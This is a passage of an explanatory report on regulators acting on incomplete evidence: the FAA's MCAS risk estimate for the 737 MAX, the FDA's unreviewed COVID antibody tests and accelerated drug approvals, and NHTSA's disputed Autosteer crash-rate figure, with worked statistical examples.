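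The lifetime figure does not directly show whether it was safe to wait for a fix. Dickson said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to change MCAS, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and the fleet still had only 387 aircraft that March. The table gives a rough estimate of the risk during the eight-month wait, assuming the lifetime risk is spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft for 30 years. These are not the FAA's figures, and the true risk would be higher if some of those aircraft flew for less than 30 years.

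| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes during an eight-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 |

Under the FAA's assumption about how often crews would fail, the chance of another crash before the fix was about one in 36. That is very high for an airliner, but it may help explain why officials thought they could wait. If one crew in 10 failed, the chance would be about one in four. The case for letting the fleet fly therefore depended mostly on the crew failure rate, which nobody had measured.

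It is unclear where the FAA got the figure of one in 100. The agency refused to discuss the MAX analysis when the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed TARAM. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, said TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". He told a reporter that, for a different analysis, he had asked several FAA pilots, received hugely varying estimates and settled on one in 100 as reasonable.

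AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes the House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to react successfully within 10 seconds. There was already some reason to doubt that figure. Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than 10 seconds, and one of the two Lion Air crews known to have faced the fault had crashed, although neither crew had seen the directive.

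Boeing also recognised that the risk was too high to leave MCAS as it was. According to documents published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing's Safety Review Board put the chance of losing an aircraft because the crew responded wrongly at more than one in a billion per flight, the board's usual threshold for treating a problem as a safety issue. Boeing later told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process in relying on the directive until the software was ready.

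The FAA changed its account of its decision to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash. At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson said the agency had not really known the root cause of the crash when it did the analysis. He later acknowledged in a written answer that it had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. He defended the decision by saying "Pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, he and other FAA officials had described the crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

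### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected this. After a second activation the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. That stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric controls briefly moved the stabiliser, which suggests someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

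The pilots had apparently followed the most important step in the directive, though not the instruction to leave the motor disconnected. The NTSB concluded that all three crews responded differently and none responded as Boeing had assumed. It accepted that training and experience also affect how pilots react, but noted that aircraft makers are supposed to limit the consequences of human error.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March and said a further risk analysis, completed the day before, supported the decision. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

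### Conditions for the return to service

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off whenever they assumed that pilots would respond quickly. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that would show pilots which problem to deal with first. It wanted the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the weakness too, because their aircraft might share it.

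In testimony published in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Dickson described what still had to happen before the MAX could fly again. The FAA would not delegate any of the flight control approval to Boeing. It would conduct a certification flight test, and a board with members from the US, Canada, Europe and Brazil would decide what training pilots needed. The public could comment on the training report. Dickson also promised to fly the aircraft himself before approving it.

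A separate panel, the Technical Advisory Board, had to review the final design. Its members came from bodies such as the US Air Force and NASA, and none had worked on the MAX or its certification. They flew the accident scenarios in a simulator with both the old and the new software. This was much closer to the missing test than anything Boeing had done for the original hazard assessment. In its final review, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser among the safety issues. Correcting these would make the aircraft depend less on a quick response from the crew. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020.

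The following month Congress passed a certification reform law that also ordered the National Academies' review of TARAM. The review panel found that only one recognised expert in the method remained at the FAA. In 2022 it recommended that the agency start measuring how crews perform in the wide range of situations they meet in service.

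## Medicines and tests released provisionally by the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines and medical tests companies may sell in the United States, has long experience of releasing products before the evidence is complete. Since 1992 it has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases on early signs that they work, provided the company later runs a confirmatory study to find out whether they do. In March 2020 it went further and let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without showing the agency any data, a policy it changed seven weeks later.

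### Antibody tests on sale without review

An antibody test checks a blood sample for proteins that the immune system makes after an infection. It can suggest that someone has had COVID-19, but it is poor at detecting a current infection because antibodies take about a week to appear. Demand was high in early 2020 because the United States had too few diagnostic tests and many people wondered whether they had already had the disease without noticing.

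On 16 March the FDA announced that companies could sell antibody tests once they had validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) report in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that the FDA listed the tests on its website but did not review them or set a minimum accuracy. Many buyers mistook the listing for approval, and some sellers claimed that it was. More than 175 tests entered the market, some from established diagnostics companies and others from firms that had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder".

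At the end of March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy antibody tests quickly, calling them a "simple, inexpensive means" of proving immunity. Nobody knew at the time whether people with antibodies were immune, or for how long. Several governments still considered "immunity passports" that would free people who tested positive from restrictions. Even a perfectly accurate test would have been the wrong basis for exempting people, because it could only show a past infection. In the OECD's terms, nobody had shown that the test was relevant to that purpose.

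The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later defended the March policy. In a statement quoted in *FDA tightens oversight of antibody tests for COVID* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, he said that the emergency had called for flexibility and that the FDA had understood that doctors would not diagnose COVID-19 from these tests alone. But the city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests believing they would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity (the share of people without antibodies who test negative) of 97%, but according to West and colleagues, the true figure was close to 20%.

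### Independent checks and the stricter policy

The FDA began to tighten its policy on 28 April, when it created a new route for COVID-19 antibody tests to get an emergency use authorisation, a temporary permission that requires less evidence than full approval. The National Cancer Institute or another government laboratory would run each test on at least 30 samples known to contain antibodies and 80 known not to, according to RAPS's *FDA creates umbrella emergency pathway for COVID-19 serology tests* (2020). To pass, the test needed a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. G2 Intelligence's *Agency Draws a New Line on SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Serology Tests* reports that ten of the 80 negative samples came from people with HIV, to check that the test did not react to a different infection.

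On 4 May the FDA also changed the rules for tests already on sale. Commercial manufacturers now had ten business days to apply for an authorisation and submit their validation data, and the agency published accuracy thresholds for all developers. MD+DI's *FDA Officials on COVID-19 Tests* reports that officials had by then noted a "concerning number" of commercial tests performing poorly in an independent evaluation by the National Institutes of Health.

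West and colleagues count 240 antibody tests that the FDA had barred from distribution by spring 2021. The FDA also revoked the authorisations of two tests, made by Chembio and Autobio, after they performed poorly in independent testing. It had authorised both before the government laboratories had checked them. Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* reports that the agency dropped the authorisations of 225 tests, but most of these had probably only been listed on its website and never authorised.

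The FDA did not recall tests that companies had already sold. It recommended that doctors stop using the poor ones, but a clinic that did not check the agency's website might have kept using them.

### What a positive result was worth

Even a test that met the new thresholds could mislead the person taking it. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of the population has had the virus. Of 1,000 people, 50 have been infected, and the test correctly identifies 45 of them. It also gives false positives for 5% of the other 950, or 47.5 people on average. Only 45 of the 92.5 positive results, about 49%, are correct, so someone who relaxed their precautions after a positive result would have about an even chance of never having been infected.

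This share depends heavily on how common past infection is and on the test's specificity. The table uses a sensitivity of 90% throughout, and its last column uses the specificity West and colleagues report for the Laredo tests.

| People already infected | Correct positives at 99% specificity | At 95% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% | 1% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% | 6% |
| 20% | 96% | 82% | 22% |

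In the last column, a positive result barely changes the chance that a person has had the virus. If 5% of people have had it, about 6% of those who test positive have had it.

The government's check was also too small to measure specificity precisely. A test that barely passed would correctly identify 76 of the 80 negative samples, which gives a 95% interval for its specificity of about 88% to 99%. At 5% prevalence, the share of its positive results that were correct could then be anywhere from 28% to 77%. Even if a test correctly identified all 80, its false-positive rate could still be almost 4% by the rule of three, and only 56% of its positive results would then be correct. West and colleagues recommended at least 100 positive and 100 negative samples, and ideally several hundred of each when few people have had the disease.

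A second test can make a positive result much more reliable. Doctors confirm HIV this way, and West and colleagues suggest doing the same for COVID-19 if an individual's result needs to be certain. If everyone who tested positive at 5% prevalence took a second test with the same accuracy, about 94% of those who tested positive twice would have had the virus. The gain is much smaller if both tests react to the same harmless protein in someone's blood.

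Test errors matter less in surveys of a whole population, because researchers can correct for them if they know how common they are. In the example above, 9.25% of people test positive. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 5% and dividing by 0.85 (the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) gives the true infection rate of 5%. But if the test's real false-positive rate was 8% and the researchers relied on a manufacturer's claim of 5%, they would estimate that 8.4% of people had been infected, rather than 5%. The March policy had allowed tests to be sold without independent measurements of the sensitivity and false-positive rate used in this correction.

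### The officials' later judgment

In February 2021 the two FDA officials responsible for diagnostic tests, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, reviewed the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had planned to revisit the policy after authorising several tests, but in hindsight thought it was "flawed", according to the trade publication MD+DI. They wrote that other factors may have contributed to the flood of unauthorised tests but that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen", as quoted by Quartz.

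MedTech Dive reports that one of those factors was government officials' attention to the tests as a way to reopen the economy. The agency had also failed to foresee that some companies would submit falsified data or make false claims, according to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021).

Shuren and Stenzel concluded that the FDA should not let tests onto the market without authorisation. They also wanted the government to build the capacity to evaluate tests before the next outbreak, Fierce Biotech reports. The second proposal matters more for speed, because in March 2020 the FDA had no independent laboratory ready with a panel of samples and could only trust the manufacturers or make everyone wait. A laboratory needs blood from people who have recovered to make such a panel, so some delay would have been unavoidable, but it would probably have been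 much shorter than the two months during which the FDA relied on manufacturers' claims.

### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while companies ran the long trials that ordinary approval required. A company normally has to show that a drug improves a clinical endpoint, a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Under accelerated approval, it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the clinical one, such as tumour shrinkage for survival. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) counts 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021.

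Some surrogates are good enough for ordinary approval. Lower LDL cholesterol counts as evidence that a drug reduces the risk of heart attacks, because many studies have shown that treatments that lower LDL also reduce that risk. The surrogate must predict how the outcome changes when a patient takes the drug, and a correlation between the two is not enough to show this. Accelerated approval does not require that evidence yet, and the FDA only has to judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit.

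In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it lengthened progression-free survival, the time before a tumour grows or the patient dies. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in overall survival partly to deaths caused by the treatment. Scans used to track tumour growth can't show whether the drug is also damaging the patient's heart or blood vessels.

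FDA staff may disagree about what is "reasonably likely". Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make a working form of the muscle protein dystrophin, and the drug Exondys 51 is meant to help them make a shortened version. Key staff thought that dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit. In the trials it reached less than 1%, and the boys did not do better on a walking test. But the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in 2016. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and continues to sell the drug.

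The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm caused even more controversy in 2021. After the FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval based on the clinical evidence, the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared protein deposits called amyloid plaque from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned. The FDA grants most accelerated approvals before the clinical evidence exists, but the advisers had already found the evidence for Aduhelm inadequate.

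### Makena, 2011–2023

Makena, a weekly hormone injection, was meant to help pregnant women who had already had a premature baby avoid having another. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011. The approval was based on an "intermediate clinical endpoint", according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Commissioner and Chief Scientist to Withdraw Approval of Makena*. The endpoint was early birth, which matters to patients in a way that a laboratory measurement does not. But the main reason to prevent early births is to keep babies alive and well, and the FDA was relying on fewer early births leading to healthier babies.

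The original trial had 463 participants. A little over a third of the women who took Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, was double-blind and randomly assigned 1,708 women to the drug or a placebo in a two-to-one ratio. In its 2019 results, 11.0% of the women on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and between 5% and 6% of babies in each group died or had serious complications.

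The difference of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation puts the 95% interval between about 3.7 points in the drug's favour and 2.7 points against it. PROLONG therefore did not prove that Makena had no effect, but it failed to reproduce the large benefit found in the first trial.

The drug's defenders pointed out that the women in PROLONG were at lower risk. Most lived outside the United States, partly because American women could already get Makena from their doctors and had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo. Early approval had thus made it harder to run the trial meant to check it. The women's lower risk could reasonably explain the low rate of early births, but it does not supply the missing evidence that babies benefit from the drug.

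The FDA proposed to withdraw Makena in 2020. The Hospitalist reports that the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The withdrawal took effect on 6 April 2023 and also covered eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). The process took 30 months, during which doctors could still prescribe a drug that had failed its confirmatory trial. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that when the FDA announced its decision, the commissioner, Robert Califf, called it "tragic" that researchers had not yet found an effective treatment to prevent premature birth. The lack of an alternative made the decision painful, but it was not evidence that Makena worked.

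### How many cancer drugs showed a benefit

Most research on accelerated approval concerns cancer drugs. Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim examined 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of one drug and each with at least five years for confirmatory trials. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report by the American Association for Cancer Research, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. At least nine of the 46 must therefore have gained regular approval without showing a benefit. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 22%, and trials for the remaining 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

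The 43% figure could rise. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that seven confirmatory trials had no results yet and that the researchers did not count benefits shown in other large studies. If all seven trials succeeded, the share would be 59%.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed a larger group of 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 of them to regular approval, 30 had left the market and 34 were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. These medians leave out the 34 unresolved cases, some of them old, so the typical wait is longer than they suggest. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports an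 extreme case in which conversion took 17.6 years.

Confirmatory trials showed longer overall survival for 34 of the 102 converted approvals. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of these found an improvement. On a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life, 47% of the trials that could be rated showed a high benefit, 30% an intermediate one and 23% a low one.

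A trial can also miss a real gain in survival, because patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which narrows the difference between the groups. However, many companies never run a trial that could show whether their drug extends life. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 61% of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. Such a trial may confirm that a drug shrinks tumours without showing whether patients live longer or feel better.

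Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Starting early saves time, but companies may also start sooner when they expect a drug to succeed. They also found that drugs with a proven survival benefit converted after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. They advise patients and doctors to treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

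It is less clear whether confirmation is getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to regular approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If the analysis grouped drugs by the date of their accelerated approval, part of this fall is an artefact, because a drug given accelerated approval in 2021 could count only if it received regular approval within three years. The Harvard researchers found that the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among drugs given accelerated approval in 2013–2017. In both analyses, withdrawals had become much faster.

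### The case for earlier access

The main argument for accelerated approval is that some patients will die before a confirmatory trial ends. Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, and early antiretroviral drugs for HIV reached patients through this route. Merck credits accelerated approval with making the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Keytruda later improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma compared with earlier treatments.

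One study that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite estimates that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. This averages about three and a half months per patient, although some will have gained years and others nothing. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without early approval.

Accelerated approval can be working properly even when a drug is later withdrawn. If every accelerated approval later proved correct, the FDA would probably be waiting too long. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and others, who often described Avastin's withdrawal for breast cancer as the system working as intended. They objected instead to long delays, weak surrogate endpoints and high prices for unproven drugs. Aduhelm, for example, initially cost $56,000 a year.

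Patients who get a drug from their own doctor before anyone has confirmed that it works also lack the protection of a safety board, which watches the results of a trial and can stop it. Side effects often become clear before benefits do. The gene therapy Elevidys, also for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, gained accelerated approval in 2023. In its confirmatory trial, treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, against 1.9 points for those on placebo, and the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for boys who could still walk, partly because their families valued small improvements, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. Several patients then died of liver failure.

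### The 2022 law

By 2022, companies had not completed the confirmatory trials for 104 drugs with accelerated approval, and had missed the original completion date for 35 of these, according to a government inspector's report that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. The FDA had little power to hurry the companies. A company that already sells a drug has less to gain from a trial that might take it off the market, and patients have less reason to join one once their doctor can prescribe the drug.

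In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. It allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and an FDA council to make sure the agency's divisions use accelerated approval consistently.

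Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Avastin's took 11 months and Makena's took 30, both under the old procedure. Under the new procedure, the third drug, Pepaxto for multiple myeloma, left the market seven months after the FDA first proposed withdrawing it. One case is weak evidence of the law's effect. Most companies withdraw a drug voluntarily when the FDA asks, and the agency had begun to ask more often before the law passed. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 from then until Kaltenboeck and colleagues published their report in April 2026.

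The FDA can still leave a provisionally approved drug on the market after its confirmatory trials fail. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. In 2024 its confirmatory trials failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants. The FDA refused to grant full approval but let the company keep selling the drug while it considered further data. The company withdrew Ocaliva in 2025 at the FDA's request, after the agency had found more safety problems.

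### The rules in 2026

The FDA has since issued guidance on how it will use these powers. The agency will consider a confirmatory trial under way if patients have begun to enrol, the planned completion date is realistic and the company is making progress towards it. The label must explain that the drug's clinical benefit is still uncertain. According to RAPS, the agency also will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

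Rare diseases are the main exception. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*, a law firm's summary of a January 2025 draft, notes that the FDA might not require a confirmatory trial to be under way already when the disease makes one hard to start. In September 2025 the agency granted accelerated approval to Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, based on an improvement in knee strength. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, and it had until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients.

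Accelerated approvals remain fairly rare. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* lists 14 new ones by 4 December 2025, eight of them from its cancer division. *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval* (Mishra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance backing a new surrogate for multiple myeloma: minimal residual disease, the small number of cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment.

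Ordinary approval may be changing more. In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft on the evidence a company needs to show that a drug works. The agency traditionally expected two good trials. The draft gives more weight to a single trial with other supporting evidence, which the law has allowed since 1997, but Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) notes that the draft does not explicitly make this the default. The supporting evidence can come from before the trial, unlike a confirmatory study, which follows approval. The draft also prefers clinical endpoints to surrogates "when feasible". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says this preference could signal a wider shift in the agency's view of accelerated approval. Comments on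 the draft closed on 22 September.

The 2022 law does not cover every drug approved on the basis of a surrogate endpoint. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades. Most of the approvals were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. A company with a regular approval does not have to confirm the benefit later, as the accelerated route requires, and the FDA cannot use the faster withdrawal procedure if the surrogate turns out to be wrong.

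## The US regulator's crash figure for Tesla's Autosteer

In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped "by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. Tesla was still citing the figure more than a year later as evidence that its software made cars safer. NHTSA had published it in a report closing an investigation into a possible defect. The agency does not approve new cars before they go on sale, as the FAA does with aircraft and the FDA with drugs, but investigates possible defects afterwards and can seek a recall. Two years after the report, a small data analysis company obtained the data behind the figure and found that NHTSA had left out many of the miles the cars drove before they had Autosteer.

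### The investigation behind the figure

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. In NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), investigators estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash, but neither he nor the car's automatic emergency braking system applied the brakes. The investigators did not consider the system's failure to brake a defect, because carmakers had designed such systems to prevent rear-end collisions, not collisions with crossing traffic.

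Autopilot depended on an attentive driver, much as MCAS had depended on alert pilots. The software checked for small forces on the steering wheel to tell whether someone was holding it. If the driver ignored a visual warning, a chime sounded after 15 seconds and a more insistent one 10 seconds later. After another five seconds, the car began to slow down. From September 2016, a driver who kept ignoring the warnings also lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

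NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety" from misuse. It wrote that Tesla had tested and validated its safeguards, but did not report the results. The NTSB also investigated the crash, but Insurance Journal quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying in 2017 that "system safeguards were lacking" and that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside the environment it was designed for.

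NHTSA closed the case without finding a defect, but added that this "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". It gave no comparable warning about the crash statistic.

### How NHTSA calculated the fall

NHTSA divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the number of miles driven, separately for the periods before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. It published the two rates in a chart but left out the crash and mileage totals, which appear in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had counted 86 deployments in 64.8 million miles before installation, or 1.33 per million miles. It had counted 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million, which is 39% lower.

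According to a footnote in NHTSA's report, the rates covered all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on. A crash counted as "after Autosteer" even if the driver had never used the feature. The calculation therefore compared crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, and could not show how often cars crashed while it was steering.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. A simple calculation from the crash counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 52%, so the result would have passed an ordinary significance test, though such a test assumes that the mileage is right.

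### How missing mileage inflated the earlier rate

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after. If the two readings were the same, the mileage at installation was clear. For many cars, the readings were thousands of miles apart or the earlier one was missing. NHTSA left out the miles between the readings but still counted airbag deployments from the whole period.

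Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before they get Autosteer and 10,000 miles after, with one airbag crash per million miles throughout. Each period then has 10 crashes in 10 million miles. If the earlier mileage is missing for 400 of the cars, the analyst divides the same 10 crashes by 6 million miles and gets a rate of 1.67 per million miles. Autosteer then seems to have cut the crash rate by 40%, although it had no effect.

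The table shows how complete the mileage records were in NHTSA's data. It omits 135 cars that had other gaps in their records, but these cars hardly affect the totals.

| Mileage records | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles counted before | Deployments after | Million miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Different readings before and after installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
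| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading before or after installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

NHTSA apparently assumed that the cars in the last row had Autosteer when they were sold, yet it counted three of their deployments as happening before installation. The last two rows add 18 deployments but no miles to the earlier period. Removing just those 18 deployments lowers the earlier rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and reduces the fall from 39% to 22%.

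The cars with two different readings are a bigger problem. About 59 million miles between their readings are unaccounted for, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted for these cars before installation. The cars' crash rate rose by about 61% after installation if they drove all of those miles before they got Autosteer, and fell by about 77% if they drove them all afterwards. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that most of the missing miles belonged to cars with very little recorded mileage before installation, and concluded that NHTSA had undercounted the earlier period more than the later one.

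A rough check is to divide the missing miles equally between the two periods and combine these cars with the ones that have exact records. This gives rates of about 0.72 before and 0.75 after, almost no change. The equal split is a guess, but the 40% figure also depended on a guess about missing data, and NHTSA had not told readers that any data were missing.

### Why the reanalysis does not show that Autosteer caused crashes

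In the 5,714 cars with exact records, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. This is the opposite of NHTSA's result, and it is the only comparison in the study with no missing mileage. But these cars are only 13% of the total and are not a random sample. The crash counts are also small, so a simple 95% interval for the rise is wide, from about 4% to more than 140%.

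NHTSA's selection of cars could also have created a rise. It studied only cars that eventually received Autosteer, so the data exclude cars wrecked before installation but include those wrecked afterwards. If one in three airbag crashes destroyed the car, the 32 recorded crashes before installation would represent about 48 real ones, and the earlier rate would be about 1.14, close to the later rate of 1.21. The true share is unknown. Quality Control Systems Corp. raised the general problem and thought it remarkable that 83 of the 86 cars with an early airbag deployment were back on the road after Autosteer was installed.

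The company also used a statistical model to allow for distance driven, and found that the odds of an airbag deployment were 2.4 times as high after installation. According to the same model, cars that drove more were less likely to have such a crash. Time off the road for repairs might explain this, but the company acknowledged that even the best records might not be accurate enough to measure Autosteer's effect with confidence.

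Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer lacked these features. This would tend to make Autosteer look better than it was. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same model and year that never had Autopilot, but it had not asked for data on them.

The company's report also cites a 2018 Highway Loss Data Institute study of insurance claims, which found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in injury or liability claims. That is some evidence of a benefit, but a much smaller one than 40%.

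### From a screening check to a safety claim

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted NHTSA's sentence on Twitter the day the report came out. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives. In March 2018, after another driver died in a crash while using Autopilot, Tesla said the US government had found that the first version of Autopilot reduced crash rates "by as much as 40 percent". NHTSA had reported that crash rates fell after one component, Autosteer, was installed, but Tesla presented this fall as an effect of the whole system.

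NHTSA publicly contradicted Tesla on 2 May 2018. The agency said it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" and had not checked whether Autosteer was on, according to Insurance Journal. It described its work as a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer had a higher crash rate, which might have called for further investigation.

This would have been a reasonable use of rough data, as long as nobody took a lower rate as proof of safety. But in 2017 NHTSA wrote that "the data show" a drop of almost 40%, without calling the comparison cursory or explaining its purpose. Tesla overstated the result, but NHTSA made that easy and took 15 months to correct it.

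Outsiders could not check the figure until NHTSA released the data in November 2018, 677 days after publishing the claim. Quality Control Systems Corp. had requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA refused the request, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", and released the data after a court ruled against it. When the reanalysis appeared, NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the findings "with interest".

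### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a new Autopilot investigation in August 2021 and came to a very different view of Tesla's safeguards. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes, of which investigators set aside 489, for example because Autopilot was off, the other driver was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

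The investigators concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit how much Autopilot allowed drivers to do. They found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. In 2017, NHTSA had thought Tesla's measures dealt with that risk. The crash counts were enough to show that the safeguards often failed to keep drivers attentive, but without mileage they cannot show whether Teslas with Autopilot crash more often than other cars.

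Tesla discussed these findings with NHTSA and in December 2023 recalled all 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot. Teslarati reports that a software update would strengthen the warnings and eventually remove access to Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

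As with the 2017 statistic, a count of installations does not show whether the software works. NHTSA had begun investigating that question in April 2024, the same day it closed the main case. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and mentions concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.

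### Full Self-Driving under investigation

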